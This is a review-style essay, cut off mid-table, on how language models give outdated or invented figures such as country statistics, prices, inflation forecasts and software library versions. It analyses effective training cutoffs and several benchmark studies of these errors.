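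The best of these models had an average error of 0.19, but all of them are long out of date. The gap between regions seems to persist in newer models. *ListQA* (2026), which tests models on lists of facts instead of statistics, found that models of every family and size still did worst on Africa and Asia. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) used more than 12,000 questions about places, some drawn from census data, and found deep limitations in how models handle the numbers.

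The averages reported by Moayeri and colleagues don't show whether models' answers were too high or too low, because their formula discards the direction of the error. They report that errors on access to electricity tended to be larger in countries where fewer people have it. A model that falls back on the typical value would produce this pattern, because most countries are close to 100%, but so would a model that had read less about poor countries. The formula would also produce it, because an answer that is ten points too high gives an error of 0.33 if the true value is 20% and 0.10 if it is 90%.

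Some of the wrong answers were far from plausible. One was off by almost exactly a factor of ten, perhaps because of an extra or missing digit. The models sometimes cited the World Bank without being asked for a source. The average error in 650 answers that mentioned it was 0.465, so the citation was no sign of accuracy.

Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, recorded the direction of errors. They gave five models the coordinates and surroundings of 2,000 places and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9 on topics such as population density. They then ranked the places by rating and compared the rankings with real data. The models ranked population density too low in Africa and India, the built-up share of land too high in poorer regions, and infant mortality too low in south and south-east Asia.

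Any imprecise ranking tends to move extreme places toward the middle, because a place near the top has much more room to fall than to rise. This could explain several of these errors, such as the models ranking India as less densely populated than it is. GPT-4 Turbo's ranks for population density had a correlation of 0.76 with the true ranks, so a place at the 90th percentile should end up at about the 80th on average. Ranking also gives both lists the same spread, so it can't show whether the model's figures are closer to typical values than the true ones are. The models were also giving ratings rather than recalling figures, and Manvi and colleagues note that the models could give the populations of these regions when asked for the numbers.

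### Computing power, where almost every figure was wrong

A believable figure may not be even roughly right. In a newer audit, *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) tested Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 on 18 statistics about AI in different countries between 2010 and 2023. He asked each model about 2,990 questions, each worded three ways, for a total of 35,880 answers. Of these, 27.4% contained a number within 10% of the true value, and 71.8% contained one outside that margin. The models refused fewer than 0.1% of the time, although the questions asked for a number only if the model had one.

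The models did worst on the total computing power used to train the AI models a country released in a given year, and on the total number of parameters in those models. Only 1.8% of the answers on these two statistics were within the margin. Llama 4 Maverick got 0 out of 342 right and Qwen3 got 1.

Hung calls the wrong answers plausible-sounding but doesn't report how far off they were, in which direction, or how they were distributed, so it's unclear whether they were typical values for training compute. The 1.8% score can't settle this, because typical values and absurd ones would both score close to zero. Training compute varies by many powers of ten, and a margin of 10% either way covers only about 0.087 of one. If a model's guesses were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, across a range of five powers of ten that contained the answer, about 1.7% of them would fall within the margin.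 Those guesses would all be ordinary values for the category, but most would be wrong by a factor of several or more.

In this audit, the models unexpectedly did better on Africa, with 35% of answers within the 10% margin, than on Europe, with 24%. Hung suggests that the margin favours countries with small values, but his example doesn't show this. He points out that 40 counts as correct when the true number is 44, while 12,000 doesn't when it is 15,000. The first answer is 9% too low and the second is 20% too low, so the margin treats the two countries alike.

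His other explanation is more convincing. The database has figures for computing power almost exclusively from a few rich countries, so those countries got more of the hardest questions. The models probably also benefited when many countries shared the same value. One question was how many AI laws a country had passed in 2023, and for most countries the answer is none, so a fallback guess of zero would often be right. This could partly explain why all four models did comparatively well on regulation, where 42% of answers were within the margin.

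### The missing measurement

None of these studies reports how often a wrong figure was closer than the true figure to the typical value for its category. Hung's method, for example, counts every number outside the 10% margin as equally wrong, whether it errs towards the typical value or away from it.

The GDP regressions come closest to this measurement, and they show displacement. But they cover only one model and one country, and they average ten answers without separating right from wrong. The other results mostly show that models are imprecise, which by itself is compatible with errors in any direction.

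Researchers could fill this gap with existing data from Moayeri and colleagues, who put about 44,500 questions to their models, as long as the models' answers were kept. The data include the true values for nearly every country, so researchers could find the median country for each statistic. They could then apply the two earlier measures, the share of errors towards the centre and the comparison of distances, using a logarithmic scale for quantities such as GDP. As in the proposed test on graphics cards, they would have to compare countries that appear about equally often in ordinary text, because the countries with the most unusual values are often the ones that appear least in the models' training text.

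## Why models give figures that were once correct

The unemployment rate for a past quarter hardly changes once the government has revised it, but a shop can change a price overnight. A model that learned the old price correctly then gives a wrong answer that is believable because it used to be true.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Most developers publish a stated cutoff and say that the training data contain nothing after that date. But a model's effective cutoff for a subject, the date its answers on that subject actually reflect, can be years earlier. A model with a stated cutoff of December 2023 may therefore give prices that are years older.

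In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed this with Wikipedia. They collected monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 heavily edited articles and measured how well several open models predicted each version. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicts best. For models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. For RedPajama, it was in 2019, although the training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

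Cheng and colleagues found two causes in the training text. New releases of Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use, contain a lot of old text, because a page last updated in 2019 may still be online in 2023. Developers also try to remove duplicates, but their programs miss copies that differ slightly, which can leave many old versions of an article alongside the newest one. Even a model trained without Wikipedia's own site matched Wikipedia versions from around January 2020, because other sites copy Wikipedia.

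For New York Times articles, the effective cutoff matched the end of the training data. Newspapers rarely rewrite published articles, so the training data contains few older versions of them. Text about prices and specifications is more like Wikipedia, because the same sentence appears with several different values.

Less has also been written about recent months, because people keep writing about a period for years afterward. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases such as "In 2015" in OLMo 2's training text, which runs to 2023. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second.

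Van Adrichem and colleagues also looked at verb tense. A model that continues "In 2015 there" with "was" is using the past tense for 2015, so the year at which "is" or "will" becomes more likely roughly marks the model's present. Across 13 open models, that year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data, while the Wikipedia method was off by 2.71 years. They conclude that tense is the better way to estimate when training data end. For someone asking about a price, the gap between the two methods matters more than which is the better estimate, because a model whose verb tenses put the present in 2022 can still reflect many pages as they were in 2019.

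Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested knowledge of the news with 1,713 questions about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025, scoring each answer from 0 to 2. Then they looked for dates at which a model's average score dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, with a stated cutoff of January 2025, had two such drops:

| Date of the events | Average score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
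| January 2021 to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

The stated cutoff matches the second drop but doesn't reveal the first. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model was trained first on text up to early 2023 and then on a smaller amount of later text. This may be right, but Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2 and two Mistral models had their first drop within about a week of the same date. Four developers are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same week, so the models may share a cause, such as the same web archives. Harder questions are a less likely cause, because Grok-4's average stayed at about 1.7 until late 2024.

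The effective cutoff also varies by subject. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on dated economic figures and share prices. Together with the other tests, their results give four different dates for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3, which have a stated cutoff of December 2023:

| Subject of the test | Model | Effective cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 |
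| Economic figures and share prices | Llama 3.3 70B | second quarter of 2021 |
| Verb tense | Llama 3.1 8B | 2022 |
| News events | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | October 2023 |

The comparison is rough because the methods and model sizes differ, but these models' knowledge of financial figures seems to end more than two years before their knowledge of the news. A monthly exchange rate probably appears on far fewer pages than a major news story.

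A stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, while preference data collected from people later adds a little newer information. A model's knowledge can therefore extend a few months past its stated cutoff, but not past its release date unless the developer later adds information to the model's standing instructions.

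### How an old price outweighs a new one

The numbers in this example are invented. A graphics card costs $499 for 36 months, and the training text contains 100 mentions of that price for each month. The maker raises the price to $599 six months before the stated cutoff. People mention the new price just as often, but the training text includes only 60% of these mentions, because many reviews and comparisons from that time aren't online yet or haven't reached the web archives.

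The old price has 36 × 100 = 3,600 mentions and the new one has 6 × 100 × 0.6 = 360. The new price's share of the evidence is

$$\frac{360}{3600 + 360} \approx 9\%$$

although it was the correct price on the day of the cutoff. If the model's probabilities followed the evidence, a program that always picks the most likely answer would say $499 every time. A program that samples would say $599 about once in eleven runs.

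More generally, if the old price lasted $N$ months, the new one has lasted $n$ months, and the training text captures a fraction $c$ of the new mentions, the new price has a share of

$$\frac{cn}{N + cn}$$

The new price overtakes the old one only when $cn$ exceeds $N$. In the example, this takes 60 months if $c$ stays at 0.6 and 36 months if the text eventually includes everything. The same arithmetic applies to software libraries, whose version numbers often change faster than prices.

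Training depends on more than how often each price appears. Articles about the price rise give both prices and make clear which is newer. Developers can also repeat sources they trust. The Pile, for example, includes Wikipedia three times. If a developer included all the text with the new price three times, the new price's share would rise from 9% to 23%, and the old price would still be more common.

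Reweighting can't help with a change made after the cutoff. If the maker raises the price again, to $649, a month after the training text ends, the text won't mention that price, and the model can't recall it however the user words the question. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. Its answer relied on older, less protective American limits and expressed no doubt that they were current. The European Union had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024, after the model's stated cutoff.

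Outdated figures can also be mistaken for plausibility bias. For example, an old core count for Nvidia's top consumer card is closer to an ordinary card's count than the current figure is, so it counts as an error towards the middle. But the model correctly recalled the count for the previous top card. The same happens with outdated figures for the top items in any category where the highest values keep rising. A test for plausibility bias should therefore leave out items whose values have changed, or at least count them separately.

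### What studies of prices have measured

Hardly anyone seems to have measured how often models recall an outdated list price for a product or service, or for access to another model. The most closely related studies test other abilities.

*AgenticShop* (2026) tests AI agents that shop on the web. Some reported the price of a neighbouring product on the page instead of the price of the one they had chosen. These agents misattributed prices they got from a live page, so fresher training data wouldn't have helped.

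*LLP* (2025) describes a system that looks up similar items to suggest prices for goods people want to sell. Its developers attributed about 40% of its failures to differences between sellers, since someone in a hurry will accept less than someone who can wait. They attributed about 20% each to incomplete descriptions, poor search results and faulty reasoning. These percentages provide little evidence about recall, because a suggested price has no single correct value.

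Tests on share prices give the best evidence that models can store exact prices. Qian and colleagues asked models to pick a company's closing price at the end of a given month from four options. GPT-5 was right 59% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 49% and GPT-4o 33%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers left out months in which repeating the previous month's price would have worked. However, a closing price from January 2021 never goes out of date, so these questions can't show whether a model would give an old price instead of a newer one.

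Archived price lists would make the missing measurement of outdated and invented figures fairly easy. Researchers could ask a model for the current price of products with a known price history, then count how many answers are the current price, a former price, or a price the product never had.

### Is the newer value missing?

In the example, the new price appears 360 times in the model's training data, which could be enough for the model to learn it. The model may have learned both prices but give the old one by default. If so, a better question would fix the error, whereas a model that never learned the new price needs to look it up.

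Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested whether four small open models prefer an outdated name even when they know the newer one. They used 8,746 changes of office holder, such as heads of government, chief executives and football coaches, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the older and newer names, with and without a date in the question. They kept only the changes for which a model gave the newer name a reasonable probability when the question had a date. In 4.1% to 10.3% of these, the model preferred the older name without a date and the newer one with it. Adding a one-line date at the start of the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases.

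The researchers selected these cases for their response to a date, so the recovery rate is less impressive than it sounds. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the older name in more than half of the changes, but proven conflicts make up only about 7% of all changes. For most of its outdated preferences, the study therefore doesn't show that the model knew the newer name.

In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. This fits the price example. The newer name appears in plenty of training text if the change is old, but in too little for a model to learn it if the change is very recent. For changes in between, a model can learn the newer name while the older one still appears in more of the text.

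*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found a much stronger bias towards old answers in current commercial models. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed the correct province for thousands of addresses. The researchers asked 67 models which province an old address belongs to. When the question mentioned the 2025 reorganisation, 20 models gave the new province at least half the time, so these 20 evidently contained information about the reform.

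Without that hint, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. In a related comparison of 16 models, 12 gave only the old province in 89% to 100% of their answers when the question had no date. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did best, but gave the new province alone only about half the time. Claude Fable 5.1 usually named the old province and then mentioned the change, which at least warns the reader.

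A question about an abolished district can sensibly refer to the old map, so the old answers can be defensible. Phan and Nguyen therefore asked about ward names that are valid today but also existed before the reform. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85% to 93% of their answers, so the old district names had probably prompted their old answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names.

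Some models got the outline of the reform right but missed many of its details. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could all identify which new province had absorbed each old one, but they named the correct new ward for only 40% to 65% of renamed wards, even when the question mentioned the reform. Similarly, a model could correctly state that a supplier has raised its prices but be unable to give the new price of each product.

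*ViAdminShift* concerns place names, not figures, and many of its results come from single runs on 80 addresses. A price rise gets far less coverage than a national reform, so outdated prices may result from missing knowledge more often than outdated province names do.

### What a date in the prompt changes

Six of the 20 models gave the new province every time when the question included "as of" and a recent month. Adding the date helped others much less. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the new province alone in only 20% of its answers when the question included a date, but in 78% when the question named the reform.

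The position of the date also mattered. Chatbots often receive today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question. With the date there and reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. GPT-6's share of old answers was 74 percentage points lower with "as of" in the question than with today's date in the system prompt. With reasoning switched on and "as of" in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. An online tool for checking the date made little difference, because five of six models without reasoning never used it unless told to.

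A chatbot that correctly says it is October 2026 may still give a price from 2024. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar mismatch in verb tense. When they told models in the system prompt that it was a different year, the models repeated that year in 94.6% of cases, but their verb tenses matched it in only 1.7%. The year a model states and the year its tenses imply also come from different stages of training. When asked the current year, OLMo 2 gave answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016 before post-training and consistently answered 2023 afterwards, but its use of tense had already settled during pretraining.

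Adding a date to a question can also introduce errors. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began assigning addresses in unchanged provinces to a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on these addresses fell by 18 to 21 points. Adding a date to a question about a stable price might likewise lead a model to invent an increase.

### Telling outdated answers from invented ones

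A former price and an invented price can look equally good. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, studied whether anything inside a model distinguishes them. They put 3,511 questions about office holders and company owners to six open models and sorted the answers into five categories:

| Category | Changed since training? | The model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
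| Stable correct | no | the right holder | Mark Carney, for the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | no | an earlier holder | Toshiba instead of Sharp, as owner of Dynabook in 2020 |
| Stale recall | yes | an earlier holder | Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique, as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 |
| Obsolete current | yes | the holder when training ended | Wolf instead of Shapiro, as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 |
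| Confabulation | yes | someone who never held the post | Bilić instead of Jelavić, as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 |

The answer about Paris Saint-Germain came from Llama 2, whose training data run to September 2022. Tuchel had left the club well before then, so the answer was already out of date when the training data ended.

The researchers trained simple detectors on the models' internal states and rated them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detectors scored 0.89 to 0.99 at separating stale recall from confabulation, and 0.83 to 0.95 at recognising that a fact had changed since training. Methods based on the model's uncertainty or on signals of correctness scored only 0.49 to 0.57 at the second task. A model's confidence can be as high for last year's price as for one that is still correct, so low confidence is a poor warning of outdated figures.

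A detector can find signs of a change that the model never read about, presumably by picking up clues that go with such changes, such as how long ago the person named took the post. The detectors need access to a model's internal states, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. Nobody has shown that the detectors work for prices or other figures.

### Do models know where their knowledge ends?

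Asking a model for its cutoff date isn't a reliable way for users to guard against outdated figures, because the answer can be wrong. Pęzik and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021. OpenAI stated July 2024, but the model's knowledge of the news dropped after September 2023. Grok-4 gave a cutoff that was a year too early.

Qian and colleagues tested models on 2,226 individual dated facts from the United States, including inflation rates, exchange rates, share prices and interest rate decisions. For each fact, a model picked a value from a short list. In a separate question, it picked a value and also said whether it knew the answer or was guessing. The accuracy in the first column below excludes numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

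| Model | Answered correctly | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed not to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 31% |

GPT-5 greatly underreported its knowledge, especially of share prices, where it reported knowing only 5%. This may be partly justified, because a rough memory can be enough to choose among four values but not to state a price to the cent. "I do not know" could therefore be a fair answer to an open question.

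Overclaiming is the greater risk for someone who wants a current figure. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to about chance for figures dated after the second quarter of 2021, yet the model claimed to know figures for another seven quarters, until early 2023. GPT-5 did much better, since its claims and its measured knowledge both stopped in the third quarter of 2024, which was also its stated cutoff.

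Telling a model to answer as if it were an earlier date made it claim to know less but barely changed its accuracy. GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. It said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "predicted" $55.51, which was exactly right. The date had much more influence in *ViAdminShift*, probably because those questions left open which map to use, whereas a question about a particular month has only one correct figure.

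### Inflation forecasts in real time

Economists who test models on past data often tell them to ignore everything after a certain date. In *ChatMacro*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) compared this method with genuine forecasts. From May 2024 to June 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo, which had no internet access, every hour to predict US inflation for the current month and the next twelve. They later asked the same question about dates from January 2019 to April 2024, telling the model to use only information available at the time.

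OpenAI gave two cutoff dates for the model, April 2023 in its announcement and December 2023 in its documentation, and Alam and colleagues used the earlier one. The table compares the model's estimates for the current month with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. It shows root-mean-square errors in percentage points, calculated from the paper's mean squared errors.

| Period | Error, GPT-4 Turbo | Error, Cleveland Fed | Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed |
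|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 to June 2025 (real time) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 54% | 15% |

The model's error was smallest in real time, but only because inflation had become much steadier. Compared with the Cleveland Fed, it did far worse after the cutoff than before, and it was wrong more often than right about whether inflation would rise or fall. The later periods cover only 12 and 14 months, so these percentages are imprecise.

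Alam and colleagues call the real-time forecasts "largely inaccurate and stale". The twelve-month forecasts started at about the same level whenever the model made them, and then followed nearly parallel paths. In its first answer, in May 2024, the model put inflation at 2.9% that month and forecast 2.3% a year later. These figures look sensible because they are close to normal inflation, and a reader could easily mistake them for an analysis of recent data. The model listed official statistics and forecasts by major institutions as its sources, but the researchers found no significant correlation between the sources it cited and its figures.

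The model's better record before the cutoff was probably due in part to hindsight. When Alam and colleagues told the model that it was May 2021 and asked it to forecast inflation a year later, 17.5% of its answers were 8.6%. Inflation hadn't exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, but the actual figure for May 2022 was 8.53%.

The researchers also gave the model the top ten Bing results for their question. Its forecasts then changed more from month to month but didn't necessarily become more accurate. Newer chatbots can search the web themselves, which should make stale forecasts rarer, though the pages they find may also be out of date.

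## Software version numbers, outdated and invented

Software versions can go out of date as quickly as prices, but public registries record when each one was released. PyPI, the official index of Python packages, lists the versions of each library (a package of ready-made code) and their release dates. Researchers can therefore sort a model's answers into versions that are current, older or never existed. Hardly anyone seems to have done this kind of sorting for prices.

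In a version number such as 2.31.0, the first part usually changes with major revisions, the second with new features and the third with small fixes. Programmers often pin a library, which means telling the installer to fetch one exact version.

### A thousand programming tasks

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on PinTrace, a set of 1,000 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow. The questions date from 2020 to 2025 and cover 267 Python libraries, all with at least one recorded security flaw. Each model answered every question in two formats. In the inline format, it had to put a version number in a comment beside each library it used. In the manifest format, it had to list the libraries and their versions in a separate requirements file.

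How often a model gave a version number depended heavily on the format. GPT-5.4 gave one for 95% of library uses inline but only 6% in the requirements file. The prompt asked for versions both times, but a requirements file also works with library names alone.

The versions GPT-5.4 gave were more reliable when it could easily have left them out. The paper's percentages imply that 198 of the model's 2,272 inline versions (9%) didn't exist, compared with 2 of 176 (1%) in the requirements file. Part of the difference may come from the file allowing ranges such as "2.0 or later", which are easier to satisfy than an exact number.

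### How many versions never existed

Of 26,691 inline library uses, 2,998 (11.2%) matched no published release. For 241 of these, PyPI had no package of that name, so the error was in the name rather than the number. Wang and colleagues describe the other 2,757 as versions that follow the library's numbering convention but were never released.

The paper reports invalid versions as a share of two different totals. Of all library uses, including those where the model gave no version, 7% to 16% had an invalid version, depending on the model. Of the versions that the models gave, 79% to 91% were valid, so 9% to 21% were invalid.

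For Qwen3-30B, the choice matters a great deal. It used libraries 2,676 times but gave only 718 versions, 148 of which didn't exist. Another 48 uses without a version also counted as invalid, presumably because PyPI didn't list the package. Its error rate is therefore 196 out of 2,676, or 7.3%, by the first measure and 148 out of 718, or 20.6%, by the second. It has the lowest rate of the ten models on one measure and the highest on the other. The second is better for studying invented figures, because a model can't invent a version that it doesn't give. Across all ten models, this rate comes to about 13.9%. (The paper's library uses for the individual models add up to 26,995 instead of 26,691, but this hardly affects the result.)

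Some of the 2,757 versions may not be inventions, because the researchers also counted releases that developers had withdrawn from PyPI. Their main example, opencv-python 4.8.0, is also doubtful. Three models gave this version 46 times in total, but the package uses four-part version numbers, such as 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76, and 4.8.0 lacks the fourth part. The category therefore seems to be broader than its description.

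OpenCV, the image-processing library that this Python package makes available, has a version 4.8.0. The models may have attached the library's version number to the package, which would make it a misattributed figure. A programmer would probably understand what the models meant, but the installer looks for an exact match and finds none.

### How old the real versions are

About six in seven of the versions the models gave existed, but many were old. The models also gave the same versions repeatedly. The requests library, which fetches web pages, has had more than 50 releases, but 75% of the versions the models gave for it were 2.31.0. For numpy, a library for numerical work, 43% were 1.24.3.

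As with prices, the most common version in the training text is often an outdated one, so these counts can't show whether a model fell back on a typical version or recalled one that used to be current. The task was also to give versions to go with the code, not the latest release, so an older version can be a good answer. It becomes an outdated figure only when someone takes it to be current.

Wang and colleagues report that the median release date of the software versions each model gave was 9 to 31 months before the model's cutoff. The table shows this lag for the five models for which they give enough detail, along with the lag behind each model's own release.

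| Model | Cutoff used | Median release date of its versions | Months before cutoff | Months before the model's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | April 2024 | July 2023 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | about April 2024 | 16 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B | December 2024 | May 2023 | 19 | 26 |
| Qwen3-235B | December 2024 | March 2023 | 21 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | January 2026 | June 2023 | 31 | 32 |

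The cutoffs may be unreliable because the developers of six of the ten models, including all those in the table except GPT-5.4, hadn't published one, so the researchers asked the model. The tests on news and dated facts showed that such answers can be wrong by a year or more. Kimi-K2.5 gave a date 21 months before its release and Qwen3.5-397B a date one month before, and these two models have the shortest and longest lags in the 9-to-31-month range. Their typical versions are only a month apart in age, so most of the difference between their lags comes from the cutoffs. The lag behind the model's release doesn't depend on the cutoff, and for these five models it was between 23 and 32 months.

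The old versions also tended to work better with an older version of Python. On a second set of 724 tasks, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's inline answers installed and passed an automatic code check under Python 3.10. Only 34% did under Python 3.12, which had removed a module that many older packages need during installation.

The paper's count for Django 6.0.1, a release of a framework for building websites, doesn't fit this pattern. It was reportedly the most common version with a known security flaw, appearing 400 times across all ten models. But it came out in January 2026, after GPT-5.4's cutoff, and the paper also reports that GPT-5.4 never gave a version from after its cutoff.

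The researchers probably supplied the number themselves. When a model gave no version, they filled in the latest release as of February 2026. They appear to have counted these filled-in versions as flawed, because they report 427 flawed versions for GPT-5.4 in the manifest format, where it gave only 176 versions in total. So in most of the 400 uses of Django 6.0.1, the model probably named Django without a version.

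This weakens the paper's claim that all the models converge on the same flawed versions, because the fill-in rule gives every model the same number. It doesn't undermine the finding about requests 2.31.0, which was no longer the latest release.

### Did six models guess numpy 2.2.5?

Six models gave numpy 2.2.5, which came out in April 2025, after their training cutoffs of April 2024 to January 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can't have learned this version and must have extrapolated from earlier ones.

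This conclusion depends on the cutoffs being accurate. Six models in the study have cutoffs in that range: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Scout, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and the two Qwen3 models. Only the first two have published cutoffs. All except Llama 4 Scout came out in July 2025 or later, so those five could have learned about numpy 2.2.5 if their training data, including any added in post-training, ran later than the researchers assumed.

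Llama 4 Scout is a stronger case, because it probably did guess the number. It came out on 5 April 2025, and developers finish training a model before they release it, so its training data almost certainly included nothing about a numpy release from the same month.

The models' agreement is weak evidence that the others guessed too. A model whose training data covered numpy only up to 2.1.3 could continue the series with 2.1.4, 2.2.0 or 2.3.0. If several models independently gave 2.2.5, shared training text would be a simpler explanation than matching guesses.

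Counting versions released after the cutoff also misses most failed guesses. A guess that happens to match a later release is counted as a real version, but one that matches no release is counted as nonexistent. The 2,757 nonexistent versions may therefore include many attempts to continue a series, though the paper doesn't report how far they were from real releases.

### What an instruction and a list changed

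Wang and colleagues then tried to improve the inline answers. In one test, they added an instruction to avoid versions with known security flaws. In another, they added a list of recommended versions to the prompt, choosing the newest release without a known flaw where one existed. The table shows the share of PinTrace tasks with a version that had a known flaw, and the share of tasks in the second set where the code passed its tests.

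| Model | Flawed version: no help, instruction, list | Tests passed: no help, instruction, list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2%, 44.0%, 10.9% | 48.6%, 46.8%, 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5%, 54.8%, 15.0% | 7.3%, 23.6%, 45.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7%, 54.9%, 22.3% | 13.5%, 28.7%, 42.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.7%, 36.8%, 23.0% | 16.2%, 15.8%, 41.1% |

The list greatly reduced the number of flawed versions, while the instruction hardly helped and seems to have made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse. The list also helped most models' code pass its tests, mainly because the libraries could now be installed. It didn't help GPT-5.4, whose libraries could mostly be installed without it. Adding documentation for the listed versions made little difference.

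The researchers tested too few prompts to support the paper's conclusion that prompting can't solve the problem. They tried only one instruction, and it didn't ask for recent versions or for versions that exist. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 passed 15 to 16 percentage points more tests with it. The instruction may have led the models to choose newer releases. It may also have led them to leave out more version numbers, which the researchers' fill-in rule would have replaced with the latest ones. The published results don't distinguish these explanations.

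### Recommending an upgrade

The software company Sonatype tested the harder question of which version a company should move to from its current one. According to *From Guesswork to Grounded*, part of Sonatype's 2026 report on the software supply chain, 27.76% of GPT-5's 36,870 recommendations named versions that didn't exist. Sonatype sells a service that looks up suitable versions and presents it as the remedy, so its estimates of costs and security gains deserve more caution than its count of nonexistent versions, which leaves less room for judgement.

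GPT-5 also rated its confidence in each recommendation:

| Confidence | Recommendations | Share that didn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1,359 | 1.7% |
| Medium | 23,463 | 19.2% |
| Low | 12,048 | 47.4% |

The confidence ratings were informative, but filtering by them wouldn't make the answers safe. Discarding every low-confidence recommendation would remove a third of the answers and still leave an error rate of about 18%. Keeping only the high-confidence ones would leave fewer than 4% of the answers. A version that exists may also be outdated, so the 98% success rate at high confidence doesn't mean those recommendations were good.

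In a later test of seven models on about 37,000 components, Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* found that the best model invented about 1 in 16 versions, down from about 1 in 4 for several older models. Over the same period, the share of answers that recommended keeping the current version rose from about 17% to 33%. Those answers can't contain a nonexistent version, because the current version number is given in the prompt.

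Sonatype attributes the improvement to caution rather than better knowledge of versions. But caution alone can't explain all of it, because the error rate also fell from roughly 30% to 9% among answers that recommended a change. The newer models may have known more versions, or they may have recommended changes only for components they knew well. Recommending no change was usually harmless, since about 93% to 95% of those answers concerned components without a known flaw.

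Sonatype also tested GPT-5 Nano, a small model, on 397 difficult components with and without access to its lookup service. With the service, the model's share of nonexistent versions fell from 88.9% to 6.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 invented 32.0% without the service. Comparing the two models without the service exaggerates the small model's weakness, because the researchers had chosen more than half of the components from its earlier failures. They also didn't give the larger models the service.

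### Why the rates differ

PinTrace let a model choose any version that suited its code, so it could pick a popular one that exists, such as requests 2.31.0. Sonatype asked for upgrades, which pushed the model towards the newest releases, the ones with the least coverage in its training text. Sonatype took its components from applications that companies scanned between June and August 2025, while GPT-5's stated cutoff is in 2024. Some current versions were probably newer than anything the model had learned, so it had to guess the next number or recommend no change.

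The libraries differed too. PinTrace used Python libraries that people ask about on Stack Overflow. Sonatype drew its sample from the direct dependencies of business applications in four ecosystems, including Java and JavaScript, according to its *Methodology*. Many of these libraries are probably more obscure, and their numbering conventions vary.

These differences would make Sonatype's rate higher, but the option of keeping the current version makes it lower. This may be why its best model had a rate of about 6%, while the lowest rate in PinTrace's inline format was about 9%. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

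### When an agent can look up the version

Coding agents, which write files and run commands by themselves, can look up a version number instead of relying on memory. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that agents specified a version for 75% of the new libraries they added to real projects. Those versions are more likely to be right if the agent looks them up first.

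Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested this with 60 tasks across six ecosystems, running each task three times. Leaving out runs that didn't add the library in question, an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 chose something other than the latest release in 29% of runs. One using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. The results varied widely between ecosystems:

| Ecosystem | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
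|---|---|---|
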